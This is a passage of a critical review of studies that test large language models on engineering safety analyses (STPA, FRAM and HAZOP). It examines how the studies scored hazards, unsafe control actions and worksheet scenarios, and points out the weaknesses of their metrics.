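In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out stand-alone risk assessments with STPA and with FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers than Gemini and kept closer to the requested format. Neither model used systems thinking or followed up on its answers to earlier prompts. In STPA, failing to follow up is as damaging as failing to use systems thinking, because each step builds on the one before.

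FRAM is a useful second test because it has even less to do with broken parts. The analyst describes everyday work as a set of functions, such as "to triage the request" or "to transport the patient", and gives each function up to six aspects: input, output, control, resource, precondition and timing. The output of one function can serve as any of the other five aspects of another function. The analyst then asks how each function varies on an ordinary day and how the variations combine. For example, a radiologist who finishes a difficult report before looking at new referrals and a porter who takes another patient first can together delay an emergency scan, though neither is doing anything wrong.

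Sujan, Slater and Crumpton, in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, give an example of a lack of systems thinking. They used GPT-3.5 and Google Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. One of them also co-wrote the study by Kaya and colleagues. Bard's account of emergency CT scans in an English hospital concentrated on errors, misunderstandings and departures from protocol. It included little about trade-offs like the radiologist's, which analysts often use FRAM to find. Bard tended to recommend clearer protocols and checks that staff follow them.

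GPT-3.5 analysed aircraft movements on the ground at a large airport, a topic the researchers chose after a fatal runway collision at Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024. Asked for hazards, it listed communication failures, failed safety checks, deviations from taxiing protocol and problems with boarding. None of these names the state to be prevented, an aircraft on a runway that another aircraft is using. The handbook's example for aircraft on the ground does roughly that: "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground". FRAM does not require hazards in that form, and the researchers found the list useful for understanding the collision. Still, Thomas found the same pattern with the satellite.

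Sujan and colleagues suggest that a model may draw more on traditional safety thinking because its literature is much larger than that of the newer approaches. This would fit the satellite trial, where ChatGPT had the current handbook but still appeared to reuse phrases from old public STPA examples, some of them outdated or wrong. Neither study tested this explanation. Sujan and colleagues also think that the wording of the prompts, which asked GPT-3.5 for "known issues and hazards", may have steered it towards a traditional answer.

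### Wrong kind of item, or missing hazard?

A model can fail at the first step by listing the wrong kind of item or by never thinking of a hazard at all, and scoring can easily mix up the two. The thermal control malfunction would be a good entry in an FMEA, but it matches none of the experts' three satellite hazards. To match one, the model would only have had to say what the malfunction does to the satellite, for example that the satellite can no longer return data. A list of component failures can therefore have a recall of zero even when its writer knows a lot about what can go wrong.

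To find the true omissions, someone has to correct the form of the items first and then see what is still missing. Thomas's long session came close to this. Some of the experts' items never appeared even after all the coaching, so ChatGPT did leave something out. But the experts listed only three hazards, so one more or less would change recall by 33 percentage points. There is fairly strong evidence that chatbots of 2024 and 2025 made errors of method, because Thomas and Kaya et al. found them independently and with different models, but very little evidence on how often they miss a hazard altogether.

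Software can catch many errors of form. *Improving System Safety in Aviation* (da Silva, Martins and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to judge whether a loss, hazard or constraint follows the handbook, using 1,084 sentences, nearly all of them from STPA presentations at MIT workshops. The classifiers correctly judged 96% of the constraints and 90% of the losses but only 79% of the hazards, which fits the impression that hazards are the hardest of the three to write. A checker like this processes one sentence at a time, so it might flag the thermal control malfunction but could not detect that the orbit had been left out.

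The same team also trained a version of Llama 3.1 to extract losses, hazards and constraints from documents that describe how a planned system will operate. Its F1 of 0.89 looks far better than ChatGPT's performance on the satellite, but the score may largely measure how well it reproduces the output of ChatGPT and Claude, which generated 99 of the 134 examples in the dataset. The other 35 used real documents.

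Omissions are harder to catch because the right list depends partly on facts that are not in any handbook. In Leveson and Thomas's method, stakeholders choose the losses before the analysis begins by saying what they value. The experts' satellite list counts harm to other operators' satellites as a loss, but an owner might not agree. Thomas's first prompt named the system and the method but no stakeholders, so ChatGPT had to answer without being told what they valued. In the hospital study, Bard's first list of functions, from the scan request to the final report, left out moving the patient to the scanner. The researchers, one of whom knew the process, spotted the gap and fixed it with a single prompt. They had no such knowledge of air traffic control, and they warn that gaps in a model's analysis can go unnoticed without it.

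## How well do models find unsafe control actions?

Once analysts have defined the hazards and control structure in an STPA, the search for unsafe control actions (UCAs) is fairly mechanical. For each command, they ask whether each of the four types of UCA could occur. A model that could not name a satellite's hazards in the right form might still answer these questions well, especially if people supply the hazards and control structure.

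### Seventy-eight questions about water heaters

Diemert and Weber tried this with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT and three water heaters. In the simplest one, a controller switches a heating element on and off using thermometer readings. The larger versions add valves that control flow into and out of the tank, and a second loop inside the plant, such as a heat exchanger. One dangerous event was water leaving the tank at more than 90 degrees Celsius.

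All 78 questions could be answered with a plain yes or no, but ChatGPT always gave reasons, and its answers averaged 121 words. The two researchers, both experienced users of STPA, labelled every word as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. General advice to install safety mechanisms, for example, counted as correct but not useful. They labelled the answers separately, then met and could change their labels. Their final agreement was high (a kappa of 0.89), but this figure doesn't measure how much they agreed before they met.

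| Water heater | Questions | Answers with something useful | Answers with an error | Incorrect words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 | 3 | 11% |
| Middle | 28 | 20 | 14 | 17% |
| Largest | 44 | 25 | 29 | 36% |
| All | 78 | 50 | 46 | 27% |

(A few of the percentages printed in the paper do not match its counts. For the largest heater, 29 of 44 answers is 66%, not 70%.)

Of the 78 answers, 50 contained something useful and 46 contained an error, so at least 18 contained both. An engineer can't accept or reject whole answers and has to check each one sentence by sentence. An answer needed only one useful word to count as useful, although every answer that met this standard had at least 23.

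One answer about the largest heater mixes all three kinds of text. Diemert and Weber asked whether opening the inflow valve too early could push the outgoing water above 90 degrees. ChatGPT correctly said no. It then explained that the heater and the surrounding air mainly determine the water's temperature, and that the inflow valve controls the flow rate but does not affect the temperature. That explanation is wrong because the incoming water, which is never hotter than 60 degrees in the description of the simplest heater, would cool a tank that is close to 90. ChatGPT's final remarks about the water level and what the controller could adjust did not help answer the question.

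An engineer who wanted only the verdict would lose nothing here. But failing to open the inflow valve could overheat the water, because the heater might stay on while no cool water comes in. Anyone who believed that the valve has no effect on temperature would miss this UCA.

Diemert and Weber had no reference analysis, so they could not calculate recall. ChatGPT was unlikely to skip a combination of command and guide phrase, because they wrote the questions themselves and left out only commands given in the wrong order. It could still miss an unsafe control action by wrongly answering no, and Diemert and Weber do not count wrong verdicts separately from wrong explanations. It could also answer yes but describe only one of several ways the event could happen. They suspect that yes-or-no questions encouraged this, and suggest asking for all the ways a command could lead to the event.

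ChatGPT also seemed to use "unlikely" and "no" interchangeably, so an engineer could not treat its wording as an estimate of probability.

The researchers thought their counts understated how useful the exercise was, because checking an explanation, even a bad one, sometimes gave them an idea that was not in the answer. This is the impression of two experts who read every word closely, and a team in a hurry may not read that way.

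### ChatGPT against published expert analyses

Qi and colleagues compared ChatGPT's results with expert lists from published STPAs of two systems, a car's automatic emergency brake and an electricity demand system that adjusts customers' power use when the grid is under strain. They tried ChatGPT in three ways on each system: with a single request, step by step without corrections, and step by step with experts revising each answer.

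They report that the single request missed some of the experts' UCAs, while both step-by-step sessions found all of them and added more. The comparison rests on one command from each system. The experts had listed four UCAs for the brake command and six for a command called "excess capacity demand". For the brake, these are the closest items in each list:

| Experts' UCA | Single request | Step by step, uncorrected | Step by step, revised by experts |
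|---|---|---|---|
| No brake command | A sensor fails to detect an obstacle | None | The brakes do not come on at all |
| Braking with no collision risk | None | False braking | Overly sensitive braking |
| Braking too late | Slow decision-making | Delayed braking | Delayed braking |
| Braking too long or too short | None | Too much or too little force | Too much or too little force |

Qi and colleagues were generous in counting two of the experts' four UCAs as found after the single request. ChatGPT had listed four "potential unsafe control actions": a sensor that misses an obstacle, an obstacle in the wrong category, a slow decision, and brakes that fail to activate. Most of these are component failures, like the hazards ChatGPT listed for the satellite, and none is a command, so a strict judge could have counted no matches.

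For the uncorrected session, the paper's appendix lists matches for only three of the four UCAs, although the main text says that ChatGPT covered all four. One of these matches pairs a fault in how long the car brakes with a fault in how hard it brakes. These are different faults, since a car can brake with the right force and still release the brakes too soon. In the session with expert revision, ChatGPT offered a much better match, a brake that fails to disengage after the car has avoided the collision, but the experts left it out of their revised list.

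A model could match the reference analysis perfectly and still produce a weak STPA, because the reference also has flaws. One of its UCAs, "Braking too long or too short causes a hazard", gives no context, though Leveson and Thomas require context in every UCA. One of the two hazards it lists for the brake is a poor or missing sensor signal, which is a cause rather than a state of the car.

### Did ChatGPT and the experts outperform experts alone?

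Qi and colleagues conclude that an expert team working closely with ChatGPT may outperform experts alone. Their best evidence is the items missing from the published analyses. For the demand system, the uncorrected session produced twelve items. In one, a local controller acts to increase the load while the central controller acts to reduce it. STPA is meant to find this kind of problem, since both controllers could be working as designed, and none of the experts' six UCAs resembles it. Some of the other items are weaker. For example, misreading sensor feedback is a possible cause of an unsafe command, so it belongs in the next step of the analysis.

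The evidence for the combination is much weaker, because the experts supplied much of the result. When they asked ChatGPT for the demand system's control structure, it described a generic arrangement of a controller, the grid and smart meters. The experts replaced this with the detailed units and signals of the published analysis. Their final list of UCAs included "DRM does not provide capacity limits when these have been modified" (the DRM is the unit that manages demand). This item appears word for word in the published list, and ChatGPT's answer contained no such item.

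The experts evidently had the published analysis in front of them, so full coverage of its unsafe control actions is expected and shows almost nothing about ChatGPT's contribution. Expert teams also both took part in the experiment and validated its results.

Even a fair count of the new items would not show whether ChatGPT outperforms human experts, because Qi and colleagues did not have a second group of experts extend the published analysis without ChatGPT. In the 2025 journal version, they changed "may outperform human experts" to "has the potential to outperform human experts", which is about as much as they could claim with ten reference unsafe control actions.

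The result for the single request is more convincing because nobody helped ChatGPT, and it fell short even under generous matching. But the result comes from one conversation per system, and ChatGPT could give a different answer when asked the same question again.

### Do larger systems get worse answers?

In Diemert and Weber's test, the share of incorrect words rose from 11% to 17% and then to 36% as the heater grew. They report both increases as statistically significant, but their significance test treats every word as a separate observation. They usually labelled whole sentences, so a single wrong sentence could add twenty incorrect words.

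It is safer to compare whole answers. The average answer contained 15.5 incorrect words for the simplest heater, 19.8 for the middle one and 41.5 for the largest. The small difference between the simplest and the middle heater could easily be chance, especially with only six answers about the simplest. Half of the answers contained an error in both cases. From the middle heater to the largest, the average rose by 21.7 words. The standard error of that difference, based on the spread of the 28 and 44 answers, is

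$$\sqrt{\frac{24.4^2}{28} + \frac{42.3^2}{44}} \approx 7.9$$

An increase of nearly three standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance, so the answers about the largest heater were probably worse. The evidence that answers get steadily worse as heater size increases is weak.

Qi and colleagues looked for the same effect and did not find it. They used control structures of low, medium and high complexity for both systems and asked ChatGPT for the UCAs of each of the 54 commands. The demand system's diagrams came from the published analysis, while ChatGPT generated the emergency brake's. Neither the number of correct UCAs per command nor the share that was correct differed significantly between the three levels. The share fell by 2 percentage points from medium to high complexity, with a confidence interval from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 5, so a large decline is unlikely. Comparisons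 with the low-complexity group are much less informative because it had only five commands.

The two results may not conflict, because the tasks were different. To say whether an inflow valve can overheat a tank, ChatGPT had to work out how the valve, the heater and the water affect one another, and each added part makes this more complex. Qi and colleagues asked for a list of UCAs for one command at a time. An answer such as "the request comes too late" is correct for nearly any command, so a bigger diagram means more questions but not necessarily harder ones. Experts also revised the answers between steps in this test. Neither study tested this explanation, and a newer version of ChatGPT might also account for part of the difference.

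Both studies used systems far smaller than industrial ones. Diemert and Weber call even their largest heater "remarkably simple" and chose systems they could describe in everyday words. They expect worse results on a real system, which would have more interactions and specialised vocabulary.

### What a more specific prompt changes

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the request matters. They took the 38 commands in the demand system's three control structures and asked ChatGPT for the UCAs of each command in three ways:

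- **Plain question:** a request with no particular format.
- **General prompt:** the same request with standard advice for writing prompts. It tells ChatGPT that it is a safety expert and asks for specific answers without repetition.
- **STPA prompt:** the fill-in sentence that asks for every type of UCA, with contexts and hazards.

This produced 114 lists. The average differences between them were:

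| Comparison | Correct UCAs per command | Share of UCAs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| STPA prompt against plain question | 0.2 fewer (not significant) | 0.09 higher |
| STPA prompt against general prompt | 1.5 fewer | 0.06 higher |
| General prompt against plain question | 1.3 more (not significant) | 0.03 higher (not significant) |

The STPA prompt produced a higher proportion of correct UCAs than the general prompt, but fewer correct UCAs in total. If the general prompt returned ten UCAs for a command, eight of them correct, the differences in the table imply that the STPA prompt would return about 7.6, of which 6.5 would be correct. The engineer would have about one fewer wrong UCA to reject but would lose one and a half correct ones.

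That is a poor trade if the engineer reads the list carefully, because crossing out a wrong UCA takes a minute and a missing one may never be found. It could be a good trade on a system with hundreds of commands, where a tired reviewer starts to approve items without checking them properly. An engineer could also run both prompts and merge the lists, which Qi and colleagues did not try.

The gain in correctness is the firmer of the two findings. The confidence interval for the gain over the plain question runs from 0.05 to 0.13. The interval for the loss of 1.5 correct UCAs runs from 0.03 to 2.97, so the loss is barely significant. Some of the general prompt's extra items may also be repeats, since the researchers' definition of a correct UCA does not exclude duplicates.

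Qi and colleagues guess that a narrow prompt makes ChatGPT more conservative, so that it offers fewer UCAs and gets more of them right. ChatGPT may also have written one UCA for each type on the list and stopped, which would leave out any further UCAs of the same type. The researchers tested only one STPA prompt. Another wording, such as one that asks for every context in which each type is unsafe, might lead ChatGPT to find more UCAs and get more of them right.

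### Half correct, or four in five?

Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas tested ChatGPT-4 in *Hazard analysis in the era of AI* (2024), and later papers describe the result differently. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that about half of the unsafe control actions needed correction by an expert. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the output was correct, and that each prompt contained only one control action and produced only one item.

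These statements are compatible, but they don't show how serious the errors in the other half were. For the solvent tank, "the controller runs the pump for too long" needs correction because it lacks a context, which an expert could add in seconds. "The level sensor starts the pump" also needs correction, but an expert would have to delete it because the sensor gives no commands. Both summaries omit which kind of error was more common, which system the researchers used and how they scored the UCAs.

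The word "correct" is also somewhat doubtful. Diemert and Weber found that 73% of the words in the output were correct and 36% were both correct and useful, but Raeisdanaei and colleagues describe them as having found less than half of the output correct. If Raeisdanaei and colleagues summarised Charalampidou and colleagues in the same way, "about half" could be the share of UCAs that were both correct and useful.

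In their own test, Raeisdanaei and colleagues tried to give the model a view of the whole system. People supplied the losses, the hazards and the control structure. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, received the control structure diagram as a picture, along with a short definition of a UCA and some examples, and had to write 50 UCAs at once. It also had to write 50 loss scenarios, the causal explanations that make up STPA's last step. In a separate test, the researchers had a model match hazards with the losses they could lead to.

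The paper describes the test material as real-world STPA models built by engineers and researchers. All of it comes from the *STPA Handbook*. The unsafe control actions and scenarios concern an aircraft's wheel brakes, and the links come from five short lists of hazards and losses, including one for a nuclear power plant and one for radiation therapy.

Annotators who knew STPA read the items in shuffled order and gave each one a single label. They adopted Diemert and Weber's three categories, but applied them to whole items instead of words:

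| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 UCAs | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The 78% success rate for UCAs therefore measures validity. The researchers did not check how many of the brake's UCAs GPT-4o had missed, and the length of the list doesn't indicate this, because they had asked for 50. They also don't report removing duplicates, and a model that has to reach 50 may well repeat itself.

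One of the first five UCAs, that the brake system's control unit "does not engage Autobrake mode when required", is linked to the hazard of aircraft flying too close together. Wheel brakes do nothing in flight, and "when required" doesn't specify a context. The paper prints this UCA as a sample of the output without giving its label, but it makes the labels look lenient, or at least shows what an engineer would still have to check. The other four are much better. In them, the autobrake fails to brake in an emergency landing, brakes during take-off, brakes too late after a rejected take-off, or releases too early on landing.

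The 98% for loss scenarios is unreliable. The researchers' list of eight hazards included some that the handbook uses as examples for other systems, such as a satellite that cannot collect data. GPT-4o linked 22 of its 50 scenarios to such hazards, and the annotators accepted all 22. For example, they labelled "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection" correct and useful in an analysis of wheel brakes.

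Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by noting that STPA allows a scenario to link directly to a hazard without going through a UCA. That is true, but the hazard still has to belong to the system. Without those 22 scenarios, the number of valid ones falls from 49 to 27 out of 50, or 54%. The researchers are partly responsible for the error, since they put the satellite hazard in the prompt. GPT-4o avoided this error in its UCAs. All 50 concerned the wheel brakes, and none used the nuclear hazard on the list.

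A model decided whether to link the hazard and loss in each of 75 pairs. Its accuracy here, meaning agreement with the handbook, ranged from 75% for radiation therapy to 100% for the aircraft and car examples. It found every link in the handbook and added nine that the handbook doesn't contain.

At least one of those errors was probably the handbook's. In the radiation example, the handbook does not link unnecessary exposure of a bystander with physical injury to a patient or bystander, although exposure can plainly cause injury. The model lost a point for including that link.

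High agreement was also easy to reach in some cases. For military aviation, the handbook connects 19 of the 21 pairs. The model marked all 21 as connected and scored 90%, the same as a program that marks every pair as connected. Radiation therapy was a better test because the handbook connects only 4 of the 16 pairs. The model correctly rejected 8 of the other 12.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that the handbook may be in the model's training data. They found that most of the output differed from the examples in their prompt, which makes it less likely that the model simply copied them. However, the model may still have learned other analyses of the same well-known brake system.

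### Why these figures cannot be averaged

It is tempting to put 36% for 2023, "about half" for 2024 and 78% for 2025 in a row and call it progress. The models probably did improve over those years, but these figures can't show by how much. Diemert and Weber's 78 answers alone give four quite different results, depending on what one counts:

- 64% of the answers contain something useful.
- 41% of the answers contain no error.
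- 73% of the words are correct.
- 36% of the words are correct and useful.

A judge who looked only at the verdict would count the answer about the inflow valve as a success. Diemert and Weber's table lists it as both useful and faulty. An annotator who had to give the whole answer one label, as in the wheel brake test, might well have called it incorrect.

The models also had different amounts of help. Diemert and Weber asked about every combination one at a time, so ChatGPT only had to judge situations that people had already thought of. GPT-4o had to come up with the situations itself, but it was asked for any 50 UCAs, so it could choose the easy ones. Qi and colleagues made a single request, so ChatGPT had to work out the hazards, the control structure and the UCAs from little more than the name of the system.

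Recall and validity also have different denominators, so their results can't be meaningfully pooled. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, ChatGPT found two of the four UCAs written by experts, a recall of 50%. In the wheel brake test, 39 of the 50 UCAs written by the model were correct and useful, a validity of 78%. Pooling them as 41 of 54 would give 76%, which measures neither the share of real UCAs that a model finds nor the share of its output that an engineer can trust.

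Counts of UCAs are also hard to compare. Tetteh and colleagues report between 45 and 183 UCAs per system with their newer tool, using models from five vendors. The tool creates four slots for every command, so a system with more commands will usually get more UCAs whichever model is used. To find out which model is best at this step, researchers would have to give each model the same control structure and instructions, and have the same judges compare the results with one reference analysis.

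## How much of a machine-written HAZOP is valid?

In the STPA tests, people usually described the system in plain sentences or gave the model a finished control structure. A HAZOP usually starts from a P&ID, so the model must first work out how the parts are connected from a drawing. For the solvent tank, it would have to find the line from the pump to the tank, the signal from the level sensor to the controller, and the second sensor that feeds the alarm. If it matches the alarm to the wrong sensor, its answers about a high level in the tank will be wrong.

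### Reading the drawing

In *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, Zhu, Duong and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro two P&IDs, one of a nitrogen plant with 38 parts and 53 connections, and one of a plant that removes sulphur from flue gas, with 73 parts and 101 connections. In the simplest version of the test, the model received the drawing in eight slices and listed all the parts and connections in one step.

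In the two-step version, the model first listed only the tags, which are labels such as "P-101" that identify each part. A second copy of the model then worked out the connections without ever seeing the drawing. It had the list of tags and, in the best version, a short overview of the process and a document of general design rules. The researchers ran each version ten times and compared the results with a list they had made by hand:

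| Version | Nitrogen plant: parts found | Nitrogen plant: connections found | Flue gas plant: parts found | Flue gas plant: connections found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 86% | 56% | 78% | 59% |
| One step, with process overview | 87% | 60% | 78% | 67% |
| Two steps, without design rules | 100% | 50% | 100% | 38% |
| Two steps, with overview and design rules | 100% | 81% | 99.7% | 74% |

If a model misses a pipe, its HAZOP won't cover the possibility of liquid flowing backwards through it, and a pipe that the model adds by mistake may lead to a fabricated hazard. Both kinds of error remained in the best version, which made an average of 24 errors on the nitrogen plant. About 10 were missing connections. The other 14 or so were additions or connections of the wrong type, such as a signal recorded as a pipe.

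The design rules seem to account for most of the improvement in finding connections. Without them, the two-step version found fewer connections than the one-step version on both drawings. Zhu and colleagues didn't give the rules to the one-step version, so their test can't show whether splitting the task helped with connections.

Design rules could also hide the problems that a HAZOP is meant to find. Suppose the tank's alarm shares the controller's sensor. A model that fills in connections from general rules may give the alarm its own sensor, as good practice requires. The second copy of the model has no drawing to check, so it would describe a safer plant than the real one.

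The developers of ChatP&ID, the system in *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams*, tested reading by asking questions about a simple one-page P&ID. One of their 19 questions was which valves an operator would need to close to isolate a tank. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The models saw the drawing either as an image or as a graph, which here means a text file listing the parts, their specifications and their connections:

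| Model | Score from the image | Score from the graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

These scores are generous because each averages four ratings, only one of which is for correctness. An answer with the wrong pressure for a valve still earns credit for being about that valve. On questions that required tracing a flow path, GPT-5 scored 0.67 when given the image and 0.92 when given the graph.

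The gap between the columns suggests that misreading the image lowered the models' scores considerably. But the graph came from a drawing file that already stored the connections in machine-readable form, and most industrial P&IDs exist only as PDFs or on paper. They are also much denser than the test drawing and have smaller print, so the image scores would probably be lower on real plant drawings.

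Even a perfect reading of a P&ID would leave gaps in a HAZOP. *Automation for HAZOP study* (Elhosary and Moselhi, 2024) points out that the symbols are not to scale and do not show where the equipment stands. The solvent tank's P&ID could look the same whether the vent opened over an empty field or next to a furnace.

### Four models and one diagram

The most direct test of a machine-written HAZOP is *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), by Lee, Park and colleagues. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini each wrote worksheets from the same P&ID and prompt, without human help. The researchers compared these worksheets with an expert's.

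All four models had F1 scores above 86% for similarity to the expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid when judged by their meaning.

These results would contradict each other if the F1 counted matching hazards. Assume that every scenario in the expert's worksheet is valid. A model with a validity of 37% could then match the expert in at most 37% of its scenarios. Even if it had found everything on the expert's list, its F1 could be no higher than

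$$\frac{2 \times 0.37 \times 1}{0.37 + 1} = 0.54$$

The 86% must therefore describe how similar the text is, probably with an F1 that counts matching words instead of matching hazards.

Two invented worksheet rows for a reactor with a cooling water supply show how a false scenario can get a high score:

| | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | High temperature | Cooling water valve fails closed | Reaction runs away and the reactor may burst | High-temperature alarm; operator stops the feed |
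| Model | High temperature | Cooling water valve fails open | Reaction runs away and the reactor may burst | High-temperature alarm; operator stops the feed |

The rows share 20 of their 21 words, so a word-by-word F1 would be 95%. But the accident in the model's row can't happen, because opening the cooling valve makes the reactor colder. A team that believed the model might choose a valve that closes when it loses power, and a power failure would then cause the accident in the expert's row.

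HAZOP's standard vocabulary probably raises the similarity too, because worksheets for very different plants share many phrases, such as "high pressure", "valve fails closed" and "operator responds to alarm". It would help to score an expert's worksheet for a different plant against the same reference. If that worksheet reached 80%, a score of 86% would be very weak evidence that a model had understood the drawing.

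The ChatP&ID developers saw a real case of the same problem when they asked models for the set pressure of a safety valve. They scored each answer by comparing numerical representations of its meaning and the reference answer's, which should be more reliable than a word count. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the right pressure with a full explanation but scored only 0.58 because the reference answer was so short. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave a similar explanation with the wrong pressure and scored about the same.

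The number of valid scenarios in a worksheet is the more useful figure for an engineer. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. Somewhere between 19% and 37% of them were valid, or roughly 7 to 13 per worksheet. If an engineer needs two minutes to check each scenario, checking the whole worksheet takes over an hour, or about five to ten minutes per valid scenario.

The model's price hardly matters compared with the cost of that hour. Llama was the cheapest, at $0.011 per worksheet. A model that cost a hundred times as much, or $1.10, would still save money if it spared the engineer ten minutes of checking.

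### What can make a scenario invalid

In their abstract, Lee and colleagues do not say who judged validity or why scenarios failed. It would be a mistake to assume that the models made up everything in the other 63% to 81%. For the reactor, a strict judge might reject all of these:

- **"Stirrer stops, so the temperature rises"**, when the reactor has no stirrer. This is a fabricated hazard, and so is the row with the open cooling valve.
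- **"Cooling water valve fails closed"**, with a low-level alarm as the only safeguard. The danger is real, but that alarm would not detect it.
- **"Equipment failure causes high temperature"**. This is true, but too vague for anyone to act on.

An engineer would delete the first item and could repair the other two. A worksheet with a validity of 25% might still be a useful draft if most of its invalid rows are repairable, but it would be a waste of time if they describe nonexistent stirrers. The wrong safeguard is the most worrying repairable error, because a team that overlooks it may believe the plant already has protection against a runaway reaction.

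A HAZOP scenario also has several chances to go wrong. The deviation is rarely wrong, but the cause, the consequence and the safeguards all have to be right too. If a model gets each of those three right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all three right in only 34% of scenarios:

$$0.70 \times 0.70 \times 0.70 = 0.34$$

By the same calculation, a validity of 19% to 37% would correspond to getting each cell right about 57% to 72% of the time. In practice, errors tend to occur together, because a model that gets the cause wrong will often get the consequence wrong too. The calculation also assumes that one bad cell makes a scenario invalid. Under a more lenient rule, the same validity would mean that more of the individual cells were wrong.

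A validity of 19% to 37% is a poor result if the judges accepted scenarios that were missing from the expert's worksheet. If they did not, some of the "invalid" scenarios may have been new hazards, and the true validity would be higher.

Misreading the drawing and bad reasoning can both produce an invalid scenario. For example, a model may connect the cooling water line to the wrong vessel and then reason correctly from that mistake. Two of the four models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, read drawings less accurately than the other OpenAI models in the ChatP&ID test, so misreading may explain a good part of their errors. ChatP&ID argues against feeding a P&ID image straight into a model, because nobody can see what the model took from the image and the only way to improve the result is to change the model. Researchers could separate the two problems by giving each model a correct list of connections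 and measuring how much the validity rises.

### Safeguards that depend on people

Lee and colleagues found that the models' safeguards were heavily biased towards procedural measures. A procedural safeguard is something people have to do, such as following an instruction, inspecting a valve or attending a training course. For the solvent tank, an hourly check of the level would be procedural. A switch that cuts the pump's power when the level gets too high would be an engineered safeguard, and it would work even if the operator was busy.

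Procedures are a normal part of a HAZOP, and some hazards have no better protection. But an hourly check would not help much with the faster pump, which fills the last tenth of the tank in forty seconds. A worksheet that relies on checks and training could make the tank look well protected even though nobody would have time to stop the accident.

A P&ID shows relief valves, alarms and automatic shutdowns, but not what the operators do every hour or how well the company has trained them. If the safeguards column is for protection that already exists, a model working only from the drawing has no evidence for most of the procedural safeguards it lists. Those entries may be reasonable if the column also allows suggestions, but the team would still want to hear about engineered protection first.

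Procedural measures such as "train operators" and "carry out regular maintenance" are easy to suggest because they would look sensible in nearly every row of any worksheet, which may explain the bias towards them. Researchers could test this by removing a relief valve from the drawing and checking whether the model's safeguards change. If they stayed much the same, that would suggest the model was writing generic advice instead of using the drawing.

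Gemini also listed the most safeguards, an average of 1.79 per deviation. A higher count does not necessarily mean more protection. A program would count the tank's high-level alarm and the operator who stops the pump as two safeguards, but they work as one. The alarm can't stop the pump, and the operator may not know the level is high until the alarm sounds.

### Rule-based and commercial tools

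Engineers have been trying to automate HAZOP for more than 30 years. According to Elhosary and Moselhi, many earlier programs relied on rules or other forms of stored expert knowledge. One rule might be that flow downstream falls when a pump stops. Such a program gives the same answer every time, and it would list an open cooling valve as the cause of an overheated reactor only if someone had written a bad rule. But it needs a rule for every relationship and can't handle unusual situations, so it still needs specialists. Entering the plant's design was a problem long before language models, because converting a design file into the program's own format could mix up the objects in it.

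Most commercial tools do much less. Elhosary and colleagues reviewed 18 of them in 2024. Ten offered templates for recording a study, and six added libraries of items such as guide words, deviations and causes. Only two used AI. Kairos HAZOP Assistant, which costs at least $5,000 a month, combines a model of the plant with a fixed reasoning system. Its users generally liked it because it saved them data entry, but they still needed experienced people for complex scenarios.

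The other AI tool was Salus's HAZOP AI, which uses a language model. More than 150 people signed up for trials and 70 companies booked demonstrations. Users found typing in the required descriptions cumbersome, and accuracy fell when their process differed from the examples provided. The tool's output also contained hallucinations, which Elhosary and colleagues describe as guessed details or invented incidents. An invented incident can badly mislead a HAZOP team, because a past accident is strong evidence that a scenario is realistic.

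*AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, in The Chemical Engineer, describes the HAZOP.AI developers' plan for a drag-and-drop editor for process flow diagrams. The editor would have replaced some of the typing, but users would still have had to redraw the plant. Elhosary and colleagues report that Salus halted development after the feedback. Much of this feedback came from the company's founder, who had little reason to exaggerate the tool's faults, but it contains no error rates to compare with those Lee and colleagues report.

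*Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026), a research review, describes most systems as concepts, prototypes or limited pilots, with little evidence from long-term industrial use.

### Writing the worksheet in steps

Some researchers now divide the work into steps instead of asking for a whole worksheet in one prompt. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a multi-step workflow that fills in deviations, causes, consequences, safeguards and recommendations. It produces about 200 rows in 20 minutes.

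They compare different models and workflow designs for consistency, completeness and practical usefulness. They rely on experts' qualitative opinions because industrial HAZOPs are hard to obtain as references. Their one-page abstract doesn't name the models or give figures for coverage or accuracy, so speed is the only result that can be compared with other work.

The speed could easily mislead a manager. At two minutes a row, one engineer would need nearly seven hours to check 200 rows, and a team of six would spend a total of 40 working hours on them. If the rows were no better than those in Lee and colleagues' test, the team would have to reject or repair 126 to 162 of them. A multi-step workflow may well do better than a single prompt, but it would have to do much better for the 20-minute generation time to matter. Liang and Sin present the output as a first draft and expect engineers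 to spend their time reviewing it.

*AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) tested staged prompting on a portable water production system. The prompts told the model to write out its reasoning before answering (*chain of thought*) and to break the problem into small, self-contained questions (*atom of thought*). They also included a few sample answers (*few-shot examples*). An expert on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness.

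Fulford and colleagues treat the model as support for the early stages of hazard identification, and see a need for caution in parts of the work. Their review assesses coverage as well as accuracy, which is an advantage over a validity score. However, an expert who judges coverage without an independent list of hazards can only notice omissions they happen to think of.

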